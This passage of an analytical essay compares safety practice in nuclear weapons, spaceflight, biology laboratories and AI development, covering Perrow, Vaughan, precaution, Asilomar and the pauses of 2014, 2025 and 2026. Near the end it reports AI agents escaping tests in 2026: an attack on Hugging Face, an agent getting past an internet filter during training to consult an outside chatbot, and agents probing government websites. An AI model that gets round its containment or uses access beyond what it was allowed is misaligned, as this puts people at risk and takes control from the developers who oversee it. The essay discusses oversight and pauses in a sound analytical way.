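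He also thought their managers faced a dilemma. Unexpected interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, but tight coupling requires central control and strict obedience, and an organisation cannot easily have both. The Berkeley researchers replied that carriers do have both. Their crews follow the chain of command in routine work but defer to expertise when the pace picks up.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to take off, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove towards the aircraft and flashed his lights to stop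 them.

Another of Sagan's cases shows how a precaution can create a new danger. The US Air Force kept a bomber near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so the crew could check whether a sudden loss of contact with the base was caused by an attack or only a broken link. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had destroyed the radar, contact with the base and the bomber would have been lost together, as it would in a Soviet attack.

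Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow's theory predicts the wrong accident rates. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash, and no nuclear weapon had exploded by accident in more than 60 years. The airliner record is good evidence against him because there are so many flights, but the weapons record is much weaker evidence. By the rule of three, 60 years without an accidental nuclear explosion excludes only rates above 5 per cent a year. Perrow also never said how soon an accident had to happen, so the weapons record doesn't contradict his theory, but the lack of a time limit makes the theory hard to test.

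The Berkeley studies have a different weakness. The researchers chose organisations because they had good records, and organisations with poor records may have had the same habits. Leveson and colleagues also doubt that the cases refute Perrow, because engineers had deliberately made some of these systems loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and limit how one sector can affect another. The researchers had watched the aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences.

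The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Rochlin and colleagues accepted that the idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in experience and theory, but they wanted to know why some organisations did better than the theory implied.

A fair test of Perrow's claim would require engineers to rate the complexity and coupling of particular designs before seeing any accident records. Perrow admitted that he might have judged an industry's coupling partly by how often it had accidents. To test the Berkeley theory, researchers would need to assess the habits of many organisations with similar equipment and then follow all of them, whatever their accident records.

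Near misses could provide evidence sooner. Leveson and colleagues note that Sagan's cases can be read as showing either luck or a robust system. Investigators could record how many working barriers remained when each near miss ended. If several usually remained, the system has protection in reserve, but if events often ended with an improvised rescue, as at Volk Field, Perrow's theory looks more plausible.

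### How Challenger's warning signs became normal

Repeated near misses can also make people less careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When engineers found damage after an early flight in 1981, they investigated, judged it acceptable, and then treated similar damage on later flights as expected. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with damage the Shuttle had already survived and again found reasons to accept it.

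Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. At each step, people followed the official procedures and had technical reasons for their decisions, so the danger was hard for them to see. An inspector who checked only whether they had followed the procedures might have missed it too. Vaughan did not think NASA's managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold could stop the O-ring seals from working. The forecast was far colder than for any earlier flight, but the engineers could not prove that the launch was unsafe. After NASA officials challenged the warning, the company's managers withdrew it. Managers had also drawn false confidence from the backup O-ring, as Leveson and colleagues note, but the failure of the first O-ring led the backup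 to fail too.

The earlier flights had provided little evidence of safety. Hot gas had damaged seals of the kind that failed on seven of them. If such damage had destroyed the Shuttle one time in ten, the chance of surviving all seven would still have been 48 per cent:

*0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48*

The exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 35 per cent on the chance of disaster per damaged flight. Even this bound assumes that the next flight would be like the previous seven, but the weather was much colder.

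Feynman found that NASA had treated a flight's survival as proof of a safety margin. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a seal a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the seals were designed not to erode at all, so the erosion showed that NASA did not understand what was happening. One protection against this reasoning is to decide before a flight which signs of damage would stop the next one.

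### How good the evidence is

Most of the evidence about safety culture consists of case studies of organisations that did unusually well or had a disaster. These studies can show in detail how a warning was lost or how a crew recovered from a mistake, but not how much a practice reduces risk, because researchers seldom study the ordinary organisations that use it or do without it.

Surveys cover many more workplaces. Researchers ask staff questions such as whether managers put safety before production, and compare the answers with injury records. Workplaces where staff give more favorable answers tend to have fewer injuries. But when Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined earlier studies in 2010, they found that injuries predicted later answers better than answers predicted later injuries. This may be partly because people who have seen accidents think less of their managers.

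Injury rates may also be a poor guide to the risk of disasters. Gloves and handrails prevent many minor injuries but not explosions. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken its falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that the plant was safe. Similarly, a laboratory that reduces needle injuries makes its workers safer but may still have a cracked waste pipe.

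The evidence is strongest for specific practices with observable effects. For example, an anonymous report can lead an airport to change a confusing sign, whatever effect the change has on the accident rate. It is much less certain that an organisation can make a catastrophe very unlikely by adopting the right attitudes.

### The transfer to biology laboratories

High-containment laboratories already use many of these practices, but unevenly. Garbuglia and colleagues found no single international certification scheme for BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. Laboratories must renew their licences every year in Canada and the Philippines and every three years in Australia, while licences in England and Germany are permanent.

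Countries also disagree about how much containment the same microbe needs. Germany and the United Kingdom recommend BSL-4 for diagnosing Crimean–Congo haemorrhagic fever, the United States allows BSL-3, and Bulgaria and Turkey recommend BSL-2. Part of the difference may be reasonable, since laboratories can inactivate the virus before some tests.

The international standard ISO 35001 incorporates several lessons from other industries. A laboratory has to record every incident, watch for weak signals such as repeated minor equipment faults, and review all its procedures before it starts work on a new pathogen. The standard also encourages anonymous reporting of near misses. But in several European countries few laboratories use it, and some of these countries have no accredited body to carry out audits. Governments generally do not require certification before they authorise a laboratory.

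Garbuglia and colleagues think wider certification would help, though they do not compare accident rates in certified and uncertified laboratories. The Nimrod's safety case shows that a certificate may mean only that the paperwork is complete. Garbuglia and colleagues also propose an international inspection body like the IAEA. Such a body could not guarantee safety, since the IAEA was almost 30 years old when Chernobyl exploded. But a new body could collect reports of near misses in the same way across many countries, which would help fill in the missing reports and denominators in accident records.

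Carrier crews depend on intensive training, whereas students do much of the work in university laboratories. In one survey that Garbuglia and colleagues cite, 43 per cent of students answered questions about laboratory ventilation correctly, compared with 69 per cent of laboratory workers. Researchers can measure some mistakes without exposing anyone to a pathogen by using fluorescent tracers. They found between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 steps when people transferred liquids with a pipette, depending partly on experience. A laboratory could use such tests to check whether its training works before a worker handles a dangerous virus.

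### The transfer to AI developers

In 2023 Koessler and Schuett recommended that AI companies adopt ten risk assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They expected risk managers in those industries to find them obvious, and warned that the techniques would not be sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI.

One of the ten, bow tie analysis, is also an example in ISO 35001. The analyst writes a dangerous event, such as an AI agent reaching the internet during a test, in the middle of a page. Possible causes go on the left and possible consequences on the right, with the barriers drawn in between. For the Hugging Face attack of 2026, the barriers on the left would include isolating the agents from one another, and those on the right would include alarms and a way to shut the agents down. The diagram needs no probabilities and shows where only one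 barrier stands between a cause and a disaster, but it cannot include a channel that nobody has thought of.

By 2026 some developers were publishing documents that resemble safety cases, such as Anthropic's August risk report. METR publicly doubted part of that report's argument, whereas the Nimrod's independent adviser had approved a poor safety case. But METR had no power to stop a release or make Anthropic publish the evidence, while a nuclear regulator can usually demand evidence and shut a reactor down.

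Giving any employee the authority to stop work should suit AI tests well. Ending a test is nearly always safe while the agent is still inside its test environment, so an employee can do it without understanding the whole system, just as a sailor can when aborting a landing on an aircraft carrier. Stopping is more complicated once the agent has copied itself elsewhere or customers depend on the service. An employee may also hesitate to stop an expensive training run while competitors continue theirs.

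Commercial pressure is a serious obstacle, because the Berkeley researchers mostly studied organisations for which safety was part of the job. By contrast, Leveson and colleagues describe how NASA, before the loss of Columbia, gave its Shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for completing the International Space Station. Staff saw the deadline every day, although NASA's leaders said that safety came first.

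AI developers can also fall into the reasoning that Vaughan described. If an agent breaks a rule during a test and causes no harm, the developer may add a filter and continue. After several such episodes, people may come to see rule-breaking as normal. A developer can resist this by writing down in advance which behaviour would halt its work, provided it does not weaken that commitment when the behaviour appears.

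The older industries differ from new technologies mainly in that they learned from many accidents that people survived, and their machines changed slowly enough for crews to keep using those lessons. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in high-reliability organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". According to Leveson and colleagues, air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years, and aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75.

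AI developers do not know their systems in this way, and they replace them quickly. If an airline flies the same type of aircraft for 30 years and takes two years to learn from a crash, the lesson can protect passengers for most of the remaining time. If a developer releases a new model every four months and takes four months to investigate a failure, it learns about the old model just as the new one arrives. Lessons about networks, access controls and alarms should last longer, because developers can use the same equipment to contain several generations of models. However, a more capable model may find weaknesses that earlier models missed.

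Biology is somewhere in between. A modified virus may behave in ways nobody has seen, but the people, pipes and filters around it change slowly, so laboratories can learn from accidents with less dangerous microbes. AI developers can also learn from the failures of less capable models, but they would need to do so before they replace both the model and its containment.

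## Deciding when no probability can be trusted

Alarms, inspections and anonymous reports can make dangerous work safer, but somebody still has to decide whether to start, continue or stop it. The usual advice is to compare expected losses with expected benefits, which requires a probability. When nobody trusts the probability, people turn to other rules, which can lead to opposite decisions about the same experiment.

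### A limit fixed in advance

Kent would keep expected loss, but he wants society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes an experiment. Otherwise the scientists whom a laboratory chooses to consult will decide each case by their own standards. He took his example from British rules on radioactive waste, which tell operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it is below one in a million a year. Accidents of this kind would typically kill fewer than ten people, so Kent assumed five. For a disaster that would kill all six billion people then alive, the equivalent limit is:

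*0.000001 × 5 ÷ 6 billion ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year*

The limit is one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵). If future generations count equally, and humanity could last another billion years at its present size, the limit falls to 10⁻²².

Critics object that no argument can demonstrate a risk this low. The best bound on the risk from strangelets, based on the Moon's survival, was 2 in 100 billion over ten years, about 2,000 times too weak. Theoretical arguments also fall short, because if one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion, and nobody knows how to show that. In practice, the limit would forbid any experiment for which someone could describe a plausible route to global disaster.

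Kent thinks this is premature. He argues that Brookhaven's physicists could have done more theoretical work and run cautious preliminary experiments, which would almost certainly have tightened the bounds. He thinks society should reconsider a limit if it becomes clear that nobody can apply it consistently. He also accepts that his calculation leaves out the benefits of research. His argument is a good case for setting limits early, but a weaker one for this particular number.

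Some physicists preferred a looser limit, the "asteroid test". An asteroid large enough to threaten human survival hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so they would accept a man-made risk of extinction below roughly one in a billion a year. Kent answers that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

Ordinary safety limits are partly arbitrary too. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, trace the US Environmental Protection Agency's limit of one extra death per million people over a lifetime to an earlier search for a number that was essentially zero. The average person has about the same chance of dying in any given hour. Even an arbitrary limit is useful, because it stops people from choosing the limit after they have seen the risk estimate.

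### Precaution and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting without full evidence. Governments adopted a mild version at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. They agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. A laboratory that wanted to make a virus more contagious would have to show beforehand that the work was safe, and any remaining doubt would count against it.

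In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) calls the strong form of the principle "literally paralyzing" because it forbids inaction as well as action. A ban on influenza research might leave people less prepared for a natural pandemic, so supporters would have to prove that the ban was safe too.

The reply is that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. In *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours regulation, says that saving energy instead of drilling for oil at sea, for example, carries no appreciable risk. This argument is convincing when a harmless alternative exists. Mirror bacteria come close to meeting that condition, since chemists can probably get many of the expected benefits in other ways. The argument is less convincing for AI, because people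 who oppose a slowdown expect it to cause large losses too.

Sunstein kept a narrower version for catastrophes and developed it in later work such as *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). If regulators can estimate the probabilities, they should weigh the expected losses and pay extra for a margin of safety, much as people do for insurance. If they can't, they should consider maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He adds that the precaution must not cost too much or create dangers of similar size.

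Suppose the worst outcome of an experiment is a pandemic and the worst outcome of a ban is a slower start on one vaccine. Maximin favours the ban. But if someone argues that the ban could leave the world without a vaccine in a natural pandemic, the two worst outcomes look about equally bad, and maximin no longer clearly favours either option. People who disagree about the experiment can therefore continue their dispute by arguing over which worst cases to include.

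### Learning by trial and error

In *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that taking risks usually makes life safer, because people learn from errors how to recover. To prevent harm, people must know what will go wrong, how likely it is and which remedy will work. Recovering from surprises mainly requires general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and competent organisations, and a society gets more of these by trying new things.

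On this view, excessive caution also kills people, though nobody can identify the victims. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite a calculation that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a 45-year-old factory worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. They complain that advocates of precaution assume regulation itself does not harm health.

Wildavsky held to this view after the accident at Three Mile Island. In a letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979), he denied that the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". The accident fits his argument fairly well, because little radiation escaped and engineers could study what had happened.

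Trial and error fails when the first serious error is irreversible. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, so much of the remaining dispute is about which technologies produce small failures that people can learn from before a large one. A highly contagious virus might cause a disaster the first time it escapes.

The American think tank AEI applies Wildavsky's argument to AI. AEI argues that developers have to search for safety as they make progress, and that open-source models should be central to this effort because resilience requires parts of a system to face risks. The test failures of 2026 partly support the claim about searching for safety, since developers discovered weaknesses they had not foreseen. Relying on open-source models is harder to reconcile with trial and error, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people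 have copied.

### Expert alarm and Pascal's mugging

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Since nobody has experience with a new danger, he would start with warnings from credible experts. Decision-makers should not dismiss these warnings because they are unwelcome or because others attack the experts' motives. Six months before the Challenger launch, an engineer at the company that made the shuttle's boosters had warned managers in writing of a fatal accident.

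Price criticized a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He takes no side on whether the warnings are right, and he accepts that leading AI researchers are on both sides. But ignoring a true warning could do far more harm than heeding a false one, so he sets a higher standard of proof for people who want to ignore the warnings.

Price suggests one serious accident per 10 million flights, his rough figure for commercial aviation, as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-10-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths. Kent's limit amounted to about six millionths of an expected death a year. The limits proposed by these two critics of complacency differ by a factor of roughly 100 million, though Price does not say whether his applies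 to a year or to a single AI launch.

The main objection to Price's rule is Pascal's mugging, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story about the mathematician Blaise Pascal. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the man will keep his word, the mugger only has to promise more than a quadrillion times what is in the wallet. A strict believer in expected value would then hand over the wallet. In the same way, anyone might stop any project by describing a terrible enough disaster.

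Price replies that the warning has to come from people with relevant expertise, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This distinguishes AI researchers from the mugger, but nobody can check the experts' figures, so an official who thinks the true chance is one in a billion will still see their warning as no different from the mugger's threat. The reply also helps little with colliders, where the best-informed people put the risk at zero. Even someone who accepts Price's rule has agreed only to take the danger seriously, and must still choose between stopping the work, studying it and adding safeguards.

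### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose that a developer could launch a technology now or wait a year for a safety study. Waiting would cost $2 billion in lost benefits. There is a 10 per cent chance that the technology has a hidden defect, and if it does, a launch has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 trillion. The expected loss from a defective technology is therefore $100 billion. The study has an even chance of finding the defect, and repairing it would cost $20 billion. The expected saving from waiting is:

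*0.1 × 0.5 × ($100 billion − $20 billion) = $4 billion*

This is twice the cost of the delay, so the developer should wait. But changing one input at a time often reverses the answer:

| Change | Expected saving | Cost of delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 billion | $2 billion | Wait |
| The disaster would cost ten times as much | $49 billion | $2 billion | Wait |
| The chance of a defect is 1 per cent | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | Launch |
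| The study finds a defect one time in ten | $0.8 billion | $2 billion | Launch |
| A year's delay costs $10 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion | Launch |
| Nobody can repair the defect, and the technology is worth $500 billion | $0 | $2 billion | Launch |

In the last case, the study has no value if expected loss is the only criterion, because the developer would launch even after finding the defect. Delaying the launch for a study is justified on that criterion only if some possible result would change the decision.

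The chance of a defect is the hardest input to estimate, and in this case waiting is worthwhile only if that chance is above 5 per cent. The quality of the study is easier to judge, because people can ask beforehand what it will measure and which results would stop the launch.

The timing of the danger also matters. The example assumes the whole risk comes at launch. If the same risk were spread evenly over 20 years of use, the developer could start now, run the study at the same time and make the repair a year later. Waiting would then save only about $250 million, so it would be better to start. Wildavsky's approach works best in this situation.

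The loss from delaying research is the difference between what it might achieve and what other research might achieve with the same money. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that a funder who stops funding work that makes dangerous influenza strains can spend the money on other influenza research, which may also lead to unexpected discoveries. Treating everything the delayed research might achieve as lost therefore overstates the loss.

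### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and put it into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments of this kind. No accident had happened, so the case for the pause rested on a plausible route to harm and the alarm of people who understood the work.

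About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They had learned little about the actual danger in the previous seven months, but they had worked out ways to contain it, including weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and to keep postponing the most worrying experiments.

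The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in 1976. Its scientists later put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious to mice than the virus. Officials relaxed the rules as such results accumulated. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards and has lighter requirements for low-risk research.

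Asilomar is the best case for a short pause, but conditions were favourable. Few laboratories could do the work, and the people who asked for the pause were the ones who wanted to do the experiments. They could also resume with milder versions of the experiments and tighten or loosen the rules as they learned.

### The pathogen funding pauses

The American pause of October 2014 followed accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories that summer. None of the accidents involved the viruses adapted to ferrets. The pause applied to new funding, and NIH identified 18 projects that it might cover. The government asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. Work on vaccines and disease surveillance continued.

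Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause partly because they doubted the benefits of the research. Mutations can have different effects in different strains, so they are an unreliable warning sign in wild viruses. One mutation that researchers associated with severe disease and easy spread was found in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus but had neither effect there. Lipsitch argued in *Make the Pause on Risky Pathogen Research Permanent*, published in Scientific American, for ending work that creates new contagious and virulent influenza strains, but he thought that adapting MERS and SARS viruses to laboratory animals might be different.

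The government received Gryphon's assessment during the pause. A federal advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra scrutiny. In December 2017 the health department set up a panel to review proposals for such research, and officials ended the pause, still without an agreed estimate of the chance of a pandemic.

In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told funding agencies to pause or review "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Fear of a laboratory pandemic had grown since COVID-19, but this time no new accident triggered the order. According to Huxiu's Chinese-language news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

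The replacement policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than 14 months after the order. It states that some research should not happen "in any circumstance" and bans federal funding for seven categories of work, including reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of microbes, but the new policy can apply to any biological agent, according to Mondaq. Institutions that violate it can lose federal research funding for up to five years.

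Huxiu reports that the policy largely repeats the wording of the executive order, so officials seem to have learned little about the size of the risk in the meantime. The 40 suspended projects remained on hold under the policy. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so stopping research on it does little to prevent a sudden pandemic. Lipsitch said the policy might turn out too lenient or too strict. Other specialists feared that it would weaken preparation for natural outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), which gave mid-November 2026 as the policy's starting date.

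### The AI training pauses of 2026

AI developers paused some of their work in 2026 after their agents broke out of tests. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its post *Path to Astra* (2026) says it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

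Investigators learned a good deal about how the Hugging Face attack happened. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their findings two days before the large training run began, and OpenAI itself decided when to restart.

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a much broader pause, covering training, testing and use of its most capable models with software tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) says the chatbot incident triggered the pause, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) connects it with earlier incidents involving US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident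 that it had additional safeguards, which the company would judge for itself.

A new escape within about a month of the August restart suggests that OpenAI had not fixed the general problem. The first pause may still have been useful if the company closed the gaps it had found. A two-week pause is long enough to repair a known fault, but probably too short to find out how often a new model will discover unknown ones.

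In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed ways the industry could slow down, including placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

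The US administration rejected a slowdown in AI. Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. Two months earlier, the same administration had banned funding for a class of virus research, and it had no trusted probability in either case. It may have treated the two differently because it saw more to lose from slowing AI, both in money and in competition with China.

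### Whether pauses move work to less careful people

Opponents of a pause often argue that it would stop careful people but not careless ones. Lipsitch and Inglesby themselves warn that the risk could be higher if influenza experiments spread to countries with weaker safety standards. Some believers in trial and error add that people who take over a hazard may have less experience handling it.

A pause that moves work elsewhere can raise or lower the total risk, depending on how much work moves and how much more dangerous it becomes. If a tenth of the work moves and the rest stops, the total risk rises only if the new places are more than ten times as dangerous. The effect of a pause on influenza research therefore depends on the disputed safety of its laboratories. If Fouchier's laboratory is 2,000 times as safe as an average one, closing it and moving even a thousandth of its work to average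 laboratories would double the total risk. If it is only five times as safe, closing it lowers the total risk unless more than a fifth of the work moves. Neither side offers figures for how much work moved abroad after 2014.

Supporters of a pause also hope that other countries will show restraint. Lipsitch expected the rest of the world to watch what the United States did, because it was a major funder of the research. American officials have tried to limit the gaps in the 2026 policy by applying it to work they fund abroad, but this cannot stop privately funded experiments. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the policy itself calls for new legislation to cover all American organisations.

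Competition puts more pressure on AI developers. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over a competitor. A two-week pause would erase a one-week lead but not a six-month one.

Amodei's proposals partly address this problem, because companies that slow down together keep their relative positions. Each would need assurance that the others had slowed down, which outside evaluators could provide if they were free to report what they saw. A joint slowdown would not restrain a company or country that refused to take part, so the participants' lead would still limit how long they could wait.
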